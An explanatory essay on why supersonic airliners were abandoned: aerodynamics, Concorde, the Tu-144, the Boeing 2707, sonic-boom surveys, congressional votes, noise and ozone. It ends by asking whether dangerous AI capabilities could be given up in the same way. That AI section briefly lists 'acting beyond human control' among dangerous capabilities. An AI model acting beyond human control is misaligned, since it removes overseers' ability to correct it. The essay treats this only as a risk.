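# Why supersonic airliners were abandoned, and whether dangerous AI capabilities could be

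## What were supersonic airliners, and in what sense were they abandoned?

A supersonic transport, or SST, is a passenger aircraft that cruises faster than sound. Governments paid for three large SST projects in the 1960s. Britain and France built Concorde, which carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144, which carried passengers only briefly. In the United States, Boeing designed a larger and faster aircraft, the 2707, but Congress ended the programme in 1971, before any had flown. No airline flies a supersonic aircraft today.

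At the start of the 1960s, few people in aviation expected this. Charles Yeager had made the first supersonic flight in 1947, in the rocket-powered Bell X-1, and within ten years the US Air Force had a bomber, the B-58, that could briefly fly at twice the speed of sound. Jet airliners had just displaced propeller aircraft on long routes. In 1960 a US Senate subcommittee reported that aviation authorities generally saw a supersonic airliner as "the next logical step". *Supersonic Cruise Technology* (McLean 1985), a history published by NASA, uses the same phrase to describe the mood of the whole period.

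### Why fast and slow flight need different aircraft

Pressure disturbances travel through air at the speed of sound, which is about 760 miles per hour at sea level and 660 at 36,000 feet. They spread out ahead of a slow aircraft, so the air begins to move aside before the wing arrives. When an aircraft outruns them, they pile up into a shock wave, a cone of compressed air that trails back from the nose. An aircraft's Mach number, M, is its speed divided by the local speed of sound. The cone narrows as M rises. The angle μ between the cone and the line of flight is given by sin μ = 1/M, so it is 30 degrees at Mach 2 and about 22 degrees at Mach 2.7. People hear a sonic boom wherever the cone sweeps across the ground, which happens along the whole route and not only where the aircraft first passed Mach 1.

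Making shock waves takes energy, which adds drag to the aircraft. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Supersonic Flow* explains that designers can reduce this drag by sweeping the wing back until it lies behind the shock cone, where the flow over most of it stays below the speed of sound. At Mach 2, that takes a sweep of more than 60 degrees. But such a wing performs badly at low speed. Its short span causes more drag for the same lift, it must meet the air at a steep angle to lift well, and flaps are less effective on it.

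Designers measure a wing's efficiency by its ratio of lift to drag. In level flight lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust an aircraft needs is its weight divided by this ratio. Boeing's designers raised the ratio in supersonic cruise from 6.75 to 8.2 as their work went on. For an aircraft of 675,000 pounds, the weight Boeing estimated for the 2707, that increase cuts the thrust needed from 100,000 pounds to about 82,000, which reduces the fuel the aircraft must carry.

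Engines present the same conflict. Thrust is roughly the mass of air an engine moves each second, multiplied by the speed it adds to that air. At Mach 2 the air arrives at about 1,350 miles per hour, and the exhaust has to leave even faster. This suits a turbojet, which throws a fairly small amount of air backwards at high speed. At low speed it takes less fuel to push a large amount of air gently, as a turbofan does with the big fan at its front. The slower exhaust is also quieter, but a turbofan of equal thrust is wider, which adds drag in supersonic flight. Concorde's designers and Boeing's both chose turbojets with afterburners, which are very loud and burn extra fuel in a duct behind the engine to help the aircraft take off and accelerate.

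Military designers can largely avoid the problem. According to McLean, most supersonic military aircraft spent only a few minutes of each mission at the highest temperatures. They refuelled in the air or flew slowly on long trips, and their designers paid little attention to noise. Airliner designers cannot avoid the problem, because an airliner must use ordinary airports and carry enough spare fuel to fly on to another airport and wait there for a runway, all at subsonic speed. It must also hold its top speed for nearly three hours at a time, with a skin hotter than boiling water, over a working life of some 50,000 hours. In cruise at Mach 2.7, the nose of the Boeing aircraft would have stretched six inches beyond its position on the ground. Aluminium could not withstand the heat at that speed, so Boeing had to use titanium, while Concorde's designers kept to about Mach 2 and used aluminium.

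The British, French and Soviet teams compromised on a fixed, slender, roughly triangular wing with a curved front edge. At low speed and a steep angle, air rolls up into vortices above such a wing, which add enough lift for landing. Boeing tried to avoid the compromise with a "swing-wing", hinged so that the pilots could move it forward for takeoff and landing and back for cruise. This design was better aerodynamically, but it was also heavy, which is the worst drawback an SST can have.

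### Concorde, the Tu-144 and the Boeing 2707

Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty in London on 29 November 1962. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles, none of which deals with withdrawal. The two governments agreed to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally. In late 1964 the British government, alarmed at rising costs, tried to leave, but France refused to release it. Harold Wilson, then prime minister, later wrote that ministers had been warned that Britain would almost certainly lose a case in the International Court. Had it lost, Britain would have paid half the bill for an aircraft that France built alone.

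The agreement had no exit clause, which McLean thinks probably saved Concorde. No article forbade withdrawal, although the historical article *The Road to Concorde* (2002) describes the agreement as irreversible. Nor did any article provide for one partner to continue alone, as a British minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament in Hansard (1974). Britain stayed in because it expected to lose a lawsuit if it withdrew. It was also trying to join the European Common Market and did not want a public quarrel with France.

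On the day of the signing, the aviation minister, Julian Amery, told the House of Commons that he expected a first flight in 1966 and airline service by 1970 (Hansard 1962). The first flight came in March 1969, and the first passengers boarded in January 1976. In the air, Concorde performed as its designers had promised, carrying around 100 passengers across the Atlantic in about half the time of an ordinary jet. British Airways and Air France took seven each, and no other airline bought any. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal on a Paris runway, caught fire and crashed, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The surviving aircraft were modified and returned to service in November 2001, but both airlines were losing money on them and stopped flying them in 2003.

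The Soviet Tu-144 project was partly a race for prestige. Soviet agents in France collected material on Concorde, apparently including a complete set of blueprints, but the Tu-144 was not a direct copy. It first flew two months before Concorde. In June 1973 a Tu-144 broke up in the air at the Paris Air Show, killing six crew and eight people on the ground. Aeroflot began flying mail and cargo on the Tu-144 in December 1976 and passengers in November 1977. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* describes the cabin as cramped and noisy. In May 1978 an improved version caught fire in flight and made a forced landing in which several people died, and the programme never recovered.

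President Kennedy announced the American project in June 1963. The aircraft was to be bigger and faster than Concorde, and the government would pay for most of it. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) ran a design competition that lasted almost three years, but no entry met all the requirements for range, passengers and sonic boom. On the last day of 1966, the agency nevertheless chose Boeing's swing-wing design over Lockheed's fixed wing, which looked much more like Concorde's. Boeing then found that it could not build the swing-wing within the weight limit, and in 1968 it switched to a fixed wing that McLean describes as "not unlike the Lockheed configuration". By then the two rival aircraft were almost ready to fly. Congress cut off the money in March 1971, after the government had spent about a billion dollars.

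The main figures come from McLean and from Goebel (2025), in *The Rise & Fall Of The SST*, a history by an independent aviation writer:

| | Concorde | Tupolev Tu-144 | Boeing 2707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | Mach 2.05 | Mach 2.2 | Mach 2.7 (planned) |
| Passengers | about 100 | 140 (design figure) | about 300 (planned) |
| First flight | March 1969 | December 1968 | never |
| Aircraft completed | 20, of which 14 entered service | 17 | none |
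| Passenger service | 1976 to 2003 | 102 flights, beginning in 1977 | none |

### Four meanings of "abandoned"

Abandonment is a decision to stop building or using something that works, or that people expected to work. Where nobody ever started, "non-development" is the better word. "Abandoned" still covers several different events in the history of supersonic airliners, some much easier to reverse than others. A capability is what a technology can do, which is different from the products people build on it and the uses the law allows. Flight at Mach 2 is a capability, Concorde was a product, and flying Concorde at Mach 2 over Kansas would have been a use.

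Congress cancelled the Boeing 2707 before it flew, and lost fairly little by doing so because little had been built. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* suggests that the project's defenders might have won if it had been further along, with more money spent and more jobs at stake. That seems plausible, given how firmly the treaty and the money already spent tied Britain to Concorde. Research continued after the cancellation, and American engineers knew more about building a supersonic airliner ten years after the vote than they had at the time. NASA ran a supersonic cruise programme from 1972 until 1981 on roughly $8 million to $12 million a year, and McLean reports large improvements in wings, engines and structures over that period.

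Concorde and the Tu-144 were products withdrawn from service. Withdrawal is easy to undo as long as somebody keeps the hardware. In the 1990s, after the Soviet state that paid for the Tu-144 had ceased to exist, the Tupolev company took one out of storage that had been unused for years and had only 83 flying hours on it. Tupolev strengthened the wing and fitted new engines, and between 1996 and 1999 the aircraft made about 26 research flights for a joint programme with NASA.

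A third kind of abandonment was to ban one use of the aircraft rather than the aircraft itself. A US rule of 1973, the overland ban, bars civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land without special authorisation. Amery had assured the Commons in 1962 that a supersonic airliner flying high enough would not need to slow down over land, because the boom would be negligible. He badly misjudged how people would react to it. Concorde still flew at Mach 2 over the ocean for 27 years, but the ban ruled out supersonic flights across the American interior, which removed a large part of the market the designers had counted on.

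The capability was never lost, because air forces kept flying supersonic aircraft throughout. When McLean was writing in the 1980s, the US Air Force still operated the SR-71, a reconnaissance aircraft that cruised at Mach 3. Swing-wings, which Boeing had been unable to make work on its airliner, were by then in use on American fighters and bombers and on several Soviet military aircraft. The engines that Tupolev put into the old Tu-144 came from a Russian supersonic bomber, and their details were so secret that the Western partners could not inspect them. Supersonic fighters are still ordinary equipment in air forces today. The vote in Congress, the overland ban and the retirement of Concorde did not end military supersonic flight, and nobody had meant them to.

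Most military aircraft fly supersonically only in short bursts, and the US services lost interest in large, long-range supersonic aircraft after the government cancelled the B-70, a Mach 3 bomber, at the end of the 1950s. Carrying a hundred people in comfort at Mach 2 for three hours is a much rarer ability. An Air France manager once claimed that the Concorde fleets had logged more supersonic time than all the military aircraft ever built. Goebel doubts that anyone could check this, but Concorde was unusual enough for an informed person to make the claim. Since 2003 nobody has been able to offer a flight like Concorde's. The knowledge of how to do it survived, but anyone who wants to restore the service must spend years and a great deal of money. The American company Boom, which hopes to build a new supersonic airliner, first flew a two-seat, one-third-scale demonstrator in March 2024 and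 took it past Mach 1 early in 2025.

### Dangerous AI capabilities

Developers train an AI language model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well at predicting text and then at the tasks they set it. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of these open-weight models without asking or telling the developer.

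A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm at scale. Examples include finding and exploiting software flaws, helping someone make a biological weapon, and acting beyond human control. A capability can be dangerous even if it has not yet caused harm. Older or smaller models may have dangerous capabilities too, and being a frontier model does not guarantee having one.

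Many of these capabilities are dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve good or bad ends. A model that can find a weak point in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief get in. Aviation technology was also dual use, and Concorde's engines descended from those of the Vulcan, a British nuclear bomber. But a bomber and an airliner are separate machines, so a government can buy one and refuse to pay for the other, whereas an AI model's helpful and harmful abilities may be in the same set of weights.

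Two writers have already used the history of supersonic airliners to discuss computing. In his Idle Words talk *Web Design: The First 100 Years* (2014), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that airliners stopped getting faster because they were already good enough, and predicted that the Internet would settle down in the same way. In *When will language models be good enough?* (July 2026), Colin Raffel drew on Cegłowski's comparison to ask whether language models will also reach a point where further improvement is not worth its cost.

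Both were mainly asking when progress stops paying for itself. It is harder to say whether people could give up a capability because it is dangerous, and the four meanings of "abandoned" show why. The harm that SSTs did, or threatened to do, came from flying them regularly, over towns and in large numbers. Governments and airlines could prevent it just by stopping the flights, even though engineers still knew how to build the aircraft. AI developers and governments have the same options. A company can cancel a model before it finishes training or withdraw one from sale, and a legislature can forbid a particular use. But if a single misuse of a capability could do the damage, those measures may not be enough while another model with the same ability is running somewhere else. Safety might then depend on the one kind of abandonment that never happened to supersonic flight. Which of the conditions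 that stopped the supersonic airliner could hold for dangerous AI capabilities, and how much would they stop?

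## How did the sonic boom turn the American public and Congress against the aircraft?

American officials discussed the sonic boom in studies and congressional hearings between 1960 and 1963, before they had an SST programme. When President Kennedy asked Congress for money in June 1963, he listed three dangers that might justify redirecting or ending the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and "undue public disturbance" from booms. Congress ended the project eight years later, after a campaign that had begun with objections to the boom.

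### The boom carpet and Kennedy's limits

People hear a supersonic aircraft's boom along a strip of ground tens of miles wide, called the boom carpet. On a flight from New York to Los Angeles, the strip would have stretched across most of the width of the country. Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Ordinary air pressure at sea level is about 2,100 psf, so a boom of 2 psf raises it by only about 0.1 per cent. But the rise is almost instantaneous, so people hear a bang and feel the house shake.

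Larger and heavier aircraft make stronger booms, and flying higher weakens the boom on the ground. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) also describes "superbooms", which occur where an aircraft accelerates through Mach 1 or manoeuvres, or where wind and temperature focus the shock waves. Airliners would have made the superbooms from acceleration in much the same places every day, because only a few corridors lead out of any airport.

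Kennedy's proposal limited the aircraft's weight to 350,000 pounds and its boom to 1.5 pounds per square foot (psf) in cruise and 2 psf during acceleration. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the project's politics, officials thought the public would accept 1 psf. They expected scattered reactions at 1.5 psf and "probable" ones at 2 psf, particularly at night. They compared 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range, and did not consider anything stronger.

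Boeing's failure with the swing-wing led the FAA to abandon these limits. In 1968 it chose a bigger aircraft with a stronger boom over a less economical one of the original size or no aircraft at all. The design weight grew from Boeing's earlier estimate of 675,000 pounds to 750,000, and the expected boom grew to 2 psf in cruise and 3.5 psf during acceleration. An unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

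### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

The government had been testing public tolerance of sonic booms since 1961. By Bell's figures, it made 150 supersonic flights over St. Louis in 1961 and 1962, received 5,000 complaints and 1,624 damage claims, and paid out $58,648.

A much larger test began over Oklahoma City on 3 February 1964 and ran until the end of July. The FAA picked the city without asking its elected officials or residents, according to Slate's *Boom and Bust* (2014), and the local Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. About a third of the residents had personal or family ties to aviation, so the city was likely to be receptive. Even so, 655 complaints came in during the first week. An FAA spokesman suggested that nervous people might have to rely on tranquillisers, and one woman demanded that the agency stop dropping atomic bombs.

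Military jets made 1,253 booms in all, building up from one a day to eight, always in the morning or early afternoon. The FAA aimed for 1.5 psf and later for 2 psf, but the weather and practical problems weakened most of the booms. Interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago questioned almost 3,000 adults three times. They described the interviews as a general survey about living in the area, and most respondents brought up the booms themselves. Borsky (1965), in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, reported these results:

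| | After 11 weeks | After 19 weeks | After 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median boom within 8 miles of the flight track | 1.13 psf | 1.23 psf | 1.60 psf |
| Seriously annoyed ("more than a little") | 37% | 44% | 56% |
| Felt like complaining | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| Could accept eight booms a day indefinitely | 91% | 81% | 73% |

Almost everyone reported that their house rattled or shook. Within eight miles of the flight track, 40% said the booms startled or frightened them. Fewer than 5% of residents, and about one in twelve of those who were seriously annoyed, ever called the FAA's complaint centre. Most did not know where to call, and only 14% thought they had a good chance of getting anything done about the booms. An official who relied on the number of calls would have badly underestimated public annoyance.

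The percentages cover only 2,033 of the 3,000 respondents. Borsky left out the 29% who thought it improper to complain even about something annoying, because he reasonably suspected them of hiding their reactions. They had reported less annoyance than the others, so leaving them out made the city look somewhat more hostile to the booms.

Borsky thought people turned against the booms mostly because the booms grew stronger, rather than because six months of them wore people down. He had a good argument. Booms weaken with distance, so people farther from the flight track reached a given overpressure later in the test. In the first period, people within 8 miles heard booms of about 1.13 psf, and 38% of them were seriously annoyed. The figure was 37% for people 8 to 12 miles away, who heard booms of 1.10 psf in the second period, and 36% for people 12 to 16 miles away, who heard booms of 1.00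 psf in the third, although both groups had by then lived with booms for months longer.

John Dunning, who chaired the National Academy of Sciences' sonic boom committee, and Gordon Bain, who ran the SST programme at the FAA, were less sure in their commentary on the survey. They noted that the FAA had deliberately weakened the booms for part of July, with no apparent effect on public reaction. Opponents had also begun to organise by then, and a fighter with a particularly sharp boom had joined the test. If time alone made people less tolerant, even a boom that most of them accepted at first might become unacceptable over the decades an airline service would run.

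### What people believed about the aircraft

Acceptance of the booms varied more with people's beliefs about the SST than with their distance from the flight track. At the end of the test, 71% of those living nearest the track could accept eight booms a day, compared with 86% of those farthest away. The figure was 92% among people who thought that the country absolutely needed an SST and that local booms were necessary, but 57% among those who rejected both ideas. In the first of these groups, 25% were seriously annoyed, compared with 76% in the second.

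In his summary, Borsky also counts the belief that booms do no damage as favourable, but the tables behind the 92% and 57% group people only by their views on the SST and on local booms. He examined beliefs about damage separately. About 40% of residents thought booms had damaged their homes, as did 86% of those who complained. The FAA's instrumented test houses showed no significant damage, although engineers inferred that the booms had hastened hairline paint cracks in two of them.

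Borsky concluded that a good public information programme could reduce serious annoyance to nearly the 25% level. He assumed that people tolerated the booms because they believed in the aircraft. But hearing booms eight times a day also changed what people believed, and an information campaign would have had to counter that effect. At the first interview, about three-quarters of those who thought the SST absolutely necessary also thought that local booms were necessary. By the last interview, when the booms were stronger, that share had fallen to 55%.

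Borsky described those who could accept the booms as an "overwhelming majority", but more than a quarter of the people in an aviation city could not, even though the test included no night flights and its booms were weaker than those expected from the enlarged Boeing. Dunning and Bain asked how large a majority the government would need before it could call a boom acceptable, and they had no answer. In *Design Methodology for a Community Response Questionnaire on Sonic Boom Exposure*, Farbry, Fields and colleagues (1991) listed 12 American and European surveys from 1961 to 1971 and judged that none had adequately established how annoyance rises with exposure.

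### How many complaints, and how much compensation?

Histories of the test give different totals. The earliest official figures are in Borsky's report and the commentary printed with it. Time's *Learning to Love the Boom*, published soon afterwards, gave different figures, and later authors gave even higher ones.

| | Complaints | Damage claims | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borsky and the commentary | 12,400 calls | 4,530 | not given |
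| Time | 9,594, about damage to buildings | 4,629 | $12,845 on 229 claims |
| Bell | 15,452 | 4,901 | $123,070 by November 1969, with $128,788 in claims pending |
| *The Supersonic Transport* | over 15,000 | almost 5,000 | $218,000 |

Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things at different times. Time counted only complaints about buildings, and the number of claims rose as people kept filing. The payment figures differ most because the government took years to settle. The $218,000 is probably a later total, since it lies between what the government had paid by late 1969 and what it would have paid if it had met every pending claim in full. The gap between 12,400 and 15,452 complaints is harder to explain, but the larger number may include complaints that arrived late or did not go through the telephone centre.

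Military aircraft were also making the sonic boom familiar elsewhere, years before any SST could carry a passenger. In January 1965, Bain was telling reporters at a missile range in New Mexico that many damage claims were spurious when a fighter broke the sound barrier at 500 feet and knocked out windows where he was speaking. In 1967, a boom in France brought down part of a barn roof and killed three farm workers. Such incidents gave opponents examples, although a fighter at 500 feet is poor evidence of what an airliner would do from 60,000 feet or more.

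### Lundberg and the Citizens League

*The Great Boomdoggle*, Suisman's history of the movement against the SST, finds that until 1966 the opposition revolved largely around one man, the Swedish aeronautical expert Bo Lundberg. Lundberg had little support in Congress. Roman Pucinski, whose district lay beside Chicago's O'Hare airport, introduced a bill in 1963 that would in effect have banned supersonic flight over the United States, but it died in committee. He also tried to cut nearly all of that year's SST funding and lost the vote 125 to 70.

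In early 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, read an article by Lundberg in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He could find no organisation to join, so in March he and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home on evenings and weekends, using a homemade machine to address newsletters. The League grew to about 4,000 members.

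Shurcliff sent more than 20 press releases to about 200 newspapers, along with maps that let readers see whether they lived in the "bang zones" that regular SST routes would create. His handbook on the SST and the boom sold more than 100,000 copies, and the League mailed another 10,000 to members of Congress, airline officials and others. Donations from League members paid for most of the campaign against the American SST.

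General Jewell Maxwell, who directed the FAA's supersonic programme, predicted in 1968 that the public would come to accept the boom as it had accepted the unpleasant side effects of other advances in transport. The FAA continued to base many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land. The results from Oklahoma City gave little support to Maxwell's prediction, because acceptance there had fallen over six months. The booms there had also grown stronger, which could help explain the fall, but the boom expected from the planned aircraft had grown stronger too.

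### Nixon's confidential reviews

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and ordered two reviews of the SST. A committee of senior officials conducted the first. Its environmental panel reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the booms intolerable, and its economic panel doubted that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets. Outside technical experts under the physicist Richard Garwin conducted the second, and recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead with the SST anyway in September, saying he wanted the country to keep leading the world in air transport. His one concession to critics was an announcement by his transportation secretary that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States.

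The administration tried to keep both reviews from the public. Henry Reuss, a congressman from Wisconsin, obtained the committee's papers that autumn, but they barely affected that year's funding vote. When he and six colleagues asked for Garwin's report, the White House refused, calling it a confidential internal memorandum. The report became public on 21 August 1971, five months after Congress stopped the project.

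Garwin's written report therefore played no part in the decision, but he influenced it by testifying before several committees, writing to newspapers and visiting individual supporters of the project in Congress. He told these supporters that each time Boeing missed a requirement, the FAA had replaced it with an easier one. Officials who had doubts mostly kept quiet. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had written in March 1969 that the SST had "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later he told a congressman "I am a soldier" to explain why he was defending Nixon's decision.

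### The votes of 1970 and 1971

Until 1970 the project easily survived votes in Congress. William Proxmire of Wisconsin, its main opponent in the Senate, lost by 58 to 31 in 1966, by 54 to 19 in 1967 and by 58 to 22 in 1969. The two senators from Washington, Boeing's home state, held powerful committee posts and could return favours. One of them, Warren Magnuson, boasted after the 1967 vote that he could have had half of Proxmire's 19 votes if he had needed them.

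In 1970 Boeing was ready to build prototypes, and the administration asked for $290 million. It was an election year, and on 22 April the first Earth Day, a nationwide environmental teach-in, brought the SST unwelcome attention. Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had lost faith in the SST while working at the Department of Transportation, united the groups opposing it as the Coalition Against the SST, with money from a wealthy schoolteacher. The Coalition distributed Shurcliff's material and helped recruit 15 prominent economists as critics. When the department sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts each state could expect, the Coalition sent one showing that most states would pay more in taxes than they received.

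| Date | Chamber | Question | For the SST | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 1970 | House | Procedural vote protecting the $290 million | 176 | 162 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Delete the $290 million | 41 | 52 |
| 8 December 1970 | House | Accept the Senate's cut | 213 | 174 |
| 16 December 1970 | House | Procedural vote protecting a $210 million compromise | 205 | 185 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Delete the remaining money | 203 | 217 |
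| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore the money | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Strike out money to revive the project | 37 | 58 |

Most of the tallies come from Bell, who took them from the Congressional Record. Sources differ slightly on two of the votes, but not on the results. For May 1970, *The Supersonic Transport* gives 176 to 172. For the House vote of March 1971, the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) gives 217 to 204, while NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* gives 218 to 204, followed by a roll call of 215 to 204 that confirmed the decision.

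After the Senate's vote in December, opponents there blocked the $210 million compromise with a filibuster, and the two chambers agreed to fund the project only until the end of March. That forced a separate vote on the SST. In the House, tellers had counted votes on many amendments without taking names, but a new rule let clerks record how each member voted. Bell points out that members could no longer quietly support the SST while claiming at home to be neutral or opposed. The new rule cannot explain the whole reversal, because the House had backed the project on a roll call in December.

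White House pressure did not save the SST. Nixon lost the support of 17 Republican senators, more than a third of his party in the Senate, according to Time's *How the SST Died*. An aide to Magnuson later said that Washington State's two senators had persuaded, cajoled and pressured their colleagues, but that such methods stop working once the whole country is watching an issue.

By then the government had conceded that the SST would not fly supersonically over land, and the debate had moved from the boom mainly to engine noise, the ozone layer and cost. Bell later sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress and concluded that neither the environmental nor the economic case would have been enough alone to defeat the SST. Suisman nevertheless considers the boom the key to the opponents' victory. The two views are compatible, because anger about booms had created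 the organisation, the mailing lists and much of the money that opponents used in 1970, even though many of the votes they won in Congress were based on other objections.

### The overland ban

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, two years after Congress ended the American project. Members of Congress knew when they voted that the FAA intended to adopt the ban, which it had proposed in April 1970. *The Supersonic Transport* dates the ban to 1972, but the Federal Register, in which the government publishes its regulations, shows that the FAA issued the rule on 23 March 1973, published it five days later and put it into effect on 27 April.

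The rule covered territorial waters as well as land. A company could apply for authorisation to make test flights in a designated area if it showed that it could not safely or properly make them over the ocean. For any other flight, it had to prove that no measurable overpressure would reach the ground. Military aircraft were exempt because the law the FAA relied on covered only civil aircraft.

Manufacturers had asked for a limit on the strength of the boom, so that a quiet enough aircraft could fly at any speed. One commenter warned that nobody would finance a small supersonic aircraft without knowing whether it could ever operate over land. The FAA replied that it had no basis for choosing an acceptable overpressure, and the surveys had indeed settled little. Such a limit would also have been hard to enforce, since pilots cannot tell how strong their boom is on the ground. Every supersonic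 aircraft has an instrument that shows its Mach number, so it would be clear whether a crew had broken a speed limit.

The FAA also rejected a proposal to allow all booms that did no damage, because it wanted to prevent the disturbance itself. It placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly, rather than on the people below. Although it saw no emergency, it acted early so that companies would not design aircraft hoping the government would eventually permit regular booms over land.

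Some members of the public asked the FAA to forbid even test flights. The FAA refused, arguing that this would in effect abandon the technology, and that "abandonment of emergent technology is not a rational substitute for its controlled growth". It also agreed to review the rule if research showed that any of the restrictions were unnecessary.

While the FAA's proposed ban was pending, Reuss introduced a bill to forbid supersonic flights over the country unless the health secretary certified to Congress that the booms would not harm people. He feared that officials might otherwise reverse the ban if the SST could not make money without overland routes. The 1973 ban was, however, an agency rule that the FAA could change, and in June 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed to lift it.

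## What did noise limits and fears for the ozone layer add?

A ban on supersonic flight over land still allowed the airliners to fly at supersonic speed over the oceans. But they would have to take off from airports near cities and cruise much higher than ordinary jets, in a part of the atmosphere that scientists barely understood.

### Noise around airports

Supersonic airliners had loud engines because quieter ones, with a slower exhaust, would have been wider and added drag. *The Community Noise Characteristics of the Supersonic Transport* (1965) described a supersonic airliner that would be quieter around airports than existing jets, with engines that moved three or four times as much air. NASA had advised in 1960 that designers should consider noise early, and Kennedy, in his proposal, asked for an aircraft no noisier than the international jets of the day. The FAA nevertheless gave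 noise little weight when it chose an engine. According to the case history *The Supersonic Transport*, it rejected a relatively quiet turbofan from Pratt & Whitney in favour of General Electric's turbojet with an afterburner.

People who lived near airports were already complaining about ordinary jets. Congress gave the FAA power to set noise standards in 1968, and the agency issued its first rule, Part 36 of its regulations, in 1969. It limited large new subsonic jets to 108 perceived noise decibels (PNdB), a scale that gives extra weight to the tones people hear most sharply. The rule exempted supersonic aircraft. It also exempted older designs, including the Boeing 707, as George Chatham and Franklin Huddle of the Library of Congress noted in a 1971 report for Congress, also called *The Supersonic Transport*.

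Richard Garwin, who had led one of Nixon's confidential reviews, told Congress that the SST would produce 125 PNdB at the airport, as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together if each just met the new limit. His arithmetic was correct. The SST would exceed the limit by 17 decibels, and every 10 decibels multiplies the energy of a sound by ten, so it would produce 10^1.7, or about 50, times the energy. But people hear each 10 decibels as only a doubling of loudness. Chatham and Huddle called the comparison misleading and put the SST at about twice as loud as a single 707. By their own doubling rule, the SST would have sounded 2^1.7, or a little over three, times as loud as a jet that met the limit. The 707 was itself over the limit, which may explain their lower figure.

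Supporters replied that the worst noise would stay beside the runway. Boeing had also worked hard to reduce the noise farther out. *The Design of The U. S. SST for Low Community Noise* (Vachal and Florsheim, 1970) describes how Boeing gave the aircraft a broader, less sharply swept wing with flaps along both edges, so that it could fly over nearby houses on less thrust. But Laurence Moss, who organised the coalition against the SST, told Congress that the aircraft would still be as disturbing at 15 miles as an ordinary jet at one mile. In October 1970 the Federation of American Scientists sent every senator maps of the cities the noise would affect, including New York, Los Angeles and Boeing's own Seattle.

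By then a government noise limit had seriously harmed the project. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation told Boeing to meet a limit reportedly 12 decibels below the previous one, or about a sixteenth of the sound energy. To meet it, Boeing needed a heavier engine and a new wing. The aircraft was now expected to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747 while carrying two-thirds as many passengers. Boeing told the department that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production, and that the government would have to pay for any further changes.

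The project's opponents did not know this. In January 1971 Boeing publicly promised to show, "prior to production commitment", that the SST could be as quiet as the rules required of new subsonic jets. Boeing risked little by promising this if it had no plans for production. Engineers could not eliminate the sonic boom of so large an aircraft, but they could make its engines quieter by adding weight, and the 2707 had no weight to spare. Noise therefore hurt the American project partly by making a poor investment worse, months before Congress first came close to stopping it.

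### The ozone argument

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A small amount of it in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Subsonic jets cruise at around 11 km, but Boeing's SST would have cruised at about 20 km. The air there mixes vertically very slowly because it gets warmer with height, so scientists thought exhaust might stay there for two years.

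The first fears for the ozone layer were about water vapour from the aircraft. Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, told Congress in May 1970 that 500 SSTs could raise the amount of water in the stratosphere by 50% to 100% within some years, destroying some ozone and perhaps altering the climate. A Boeing scientist calculated an ozone loss of 3.8%. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, argued that the loss would cause thousands of extra cases of skin cancer a year. Chatham and Huddle were unconvinced. They pointed out that thunderstorms put far more water into the stratosphere than the aircraft would, and that measured ozone had risen by about 6% in ten years even though the stratosphere had recently become wetter.

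Aircraft engines also make nitrogen oxides, because their heat causes nitrogen and oxygen from the air to combine. In 1970, a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded that the effect of these oxides on ozone "may be neglected". On 18 March 1971, the day the House voted to stop the project, a federal advisory panel on the SST's environmental effects began a two-day meeting in Boulder, Colorado. Two scientists there estimated that nitrogen oxides would reduce ozone by only 1.8%. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, noticed that they had used a rate for one reaction that was 10,000 times too high. When he repeated the calculation with the right rate, and with a newer figure for another reaction, he got an ozone loss of 49%. Johnston (1981) recalled in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* that he asked the panel to treat nitrogen oxides as potentially important,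 and that it voted against him.

Ozone forms when sunlight splits an ordinary oxygen molecule and each loose atom joins another molecule. Nitric oxide (NO) undoes this in two steps:

1. NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂. The nitric oxide takes an atom from an ozone molecule and becomes nitrogen dioxide.
2. NO₂ + O → NO + O₂. The nitrogen dioxide gives that atom to a loose oxygen atom and becomes nitric oxide again.

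Each round removes one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom that would probably have formed another. The nitric oxide comes out unchanged, so a single molecule of it can destroy a great many ozone molecules, and a few parts per billion can matter. In some rounds, sunlight splits the nitrogen dioxide before the second step, and the freed oxygen atom forms new ozone, so there is no net loss.

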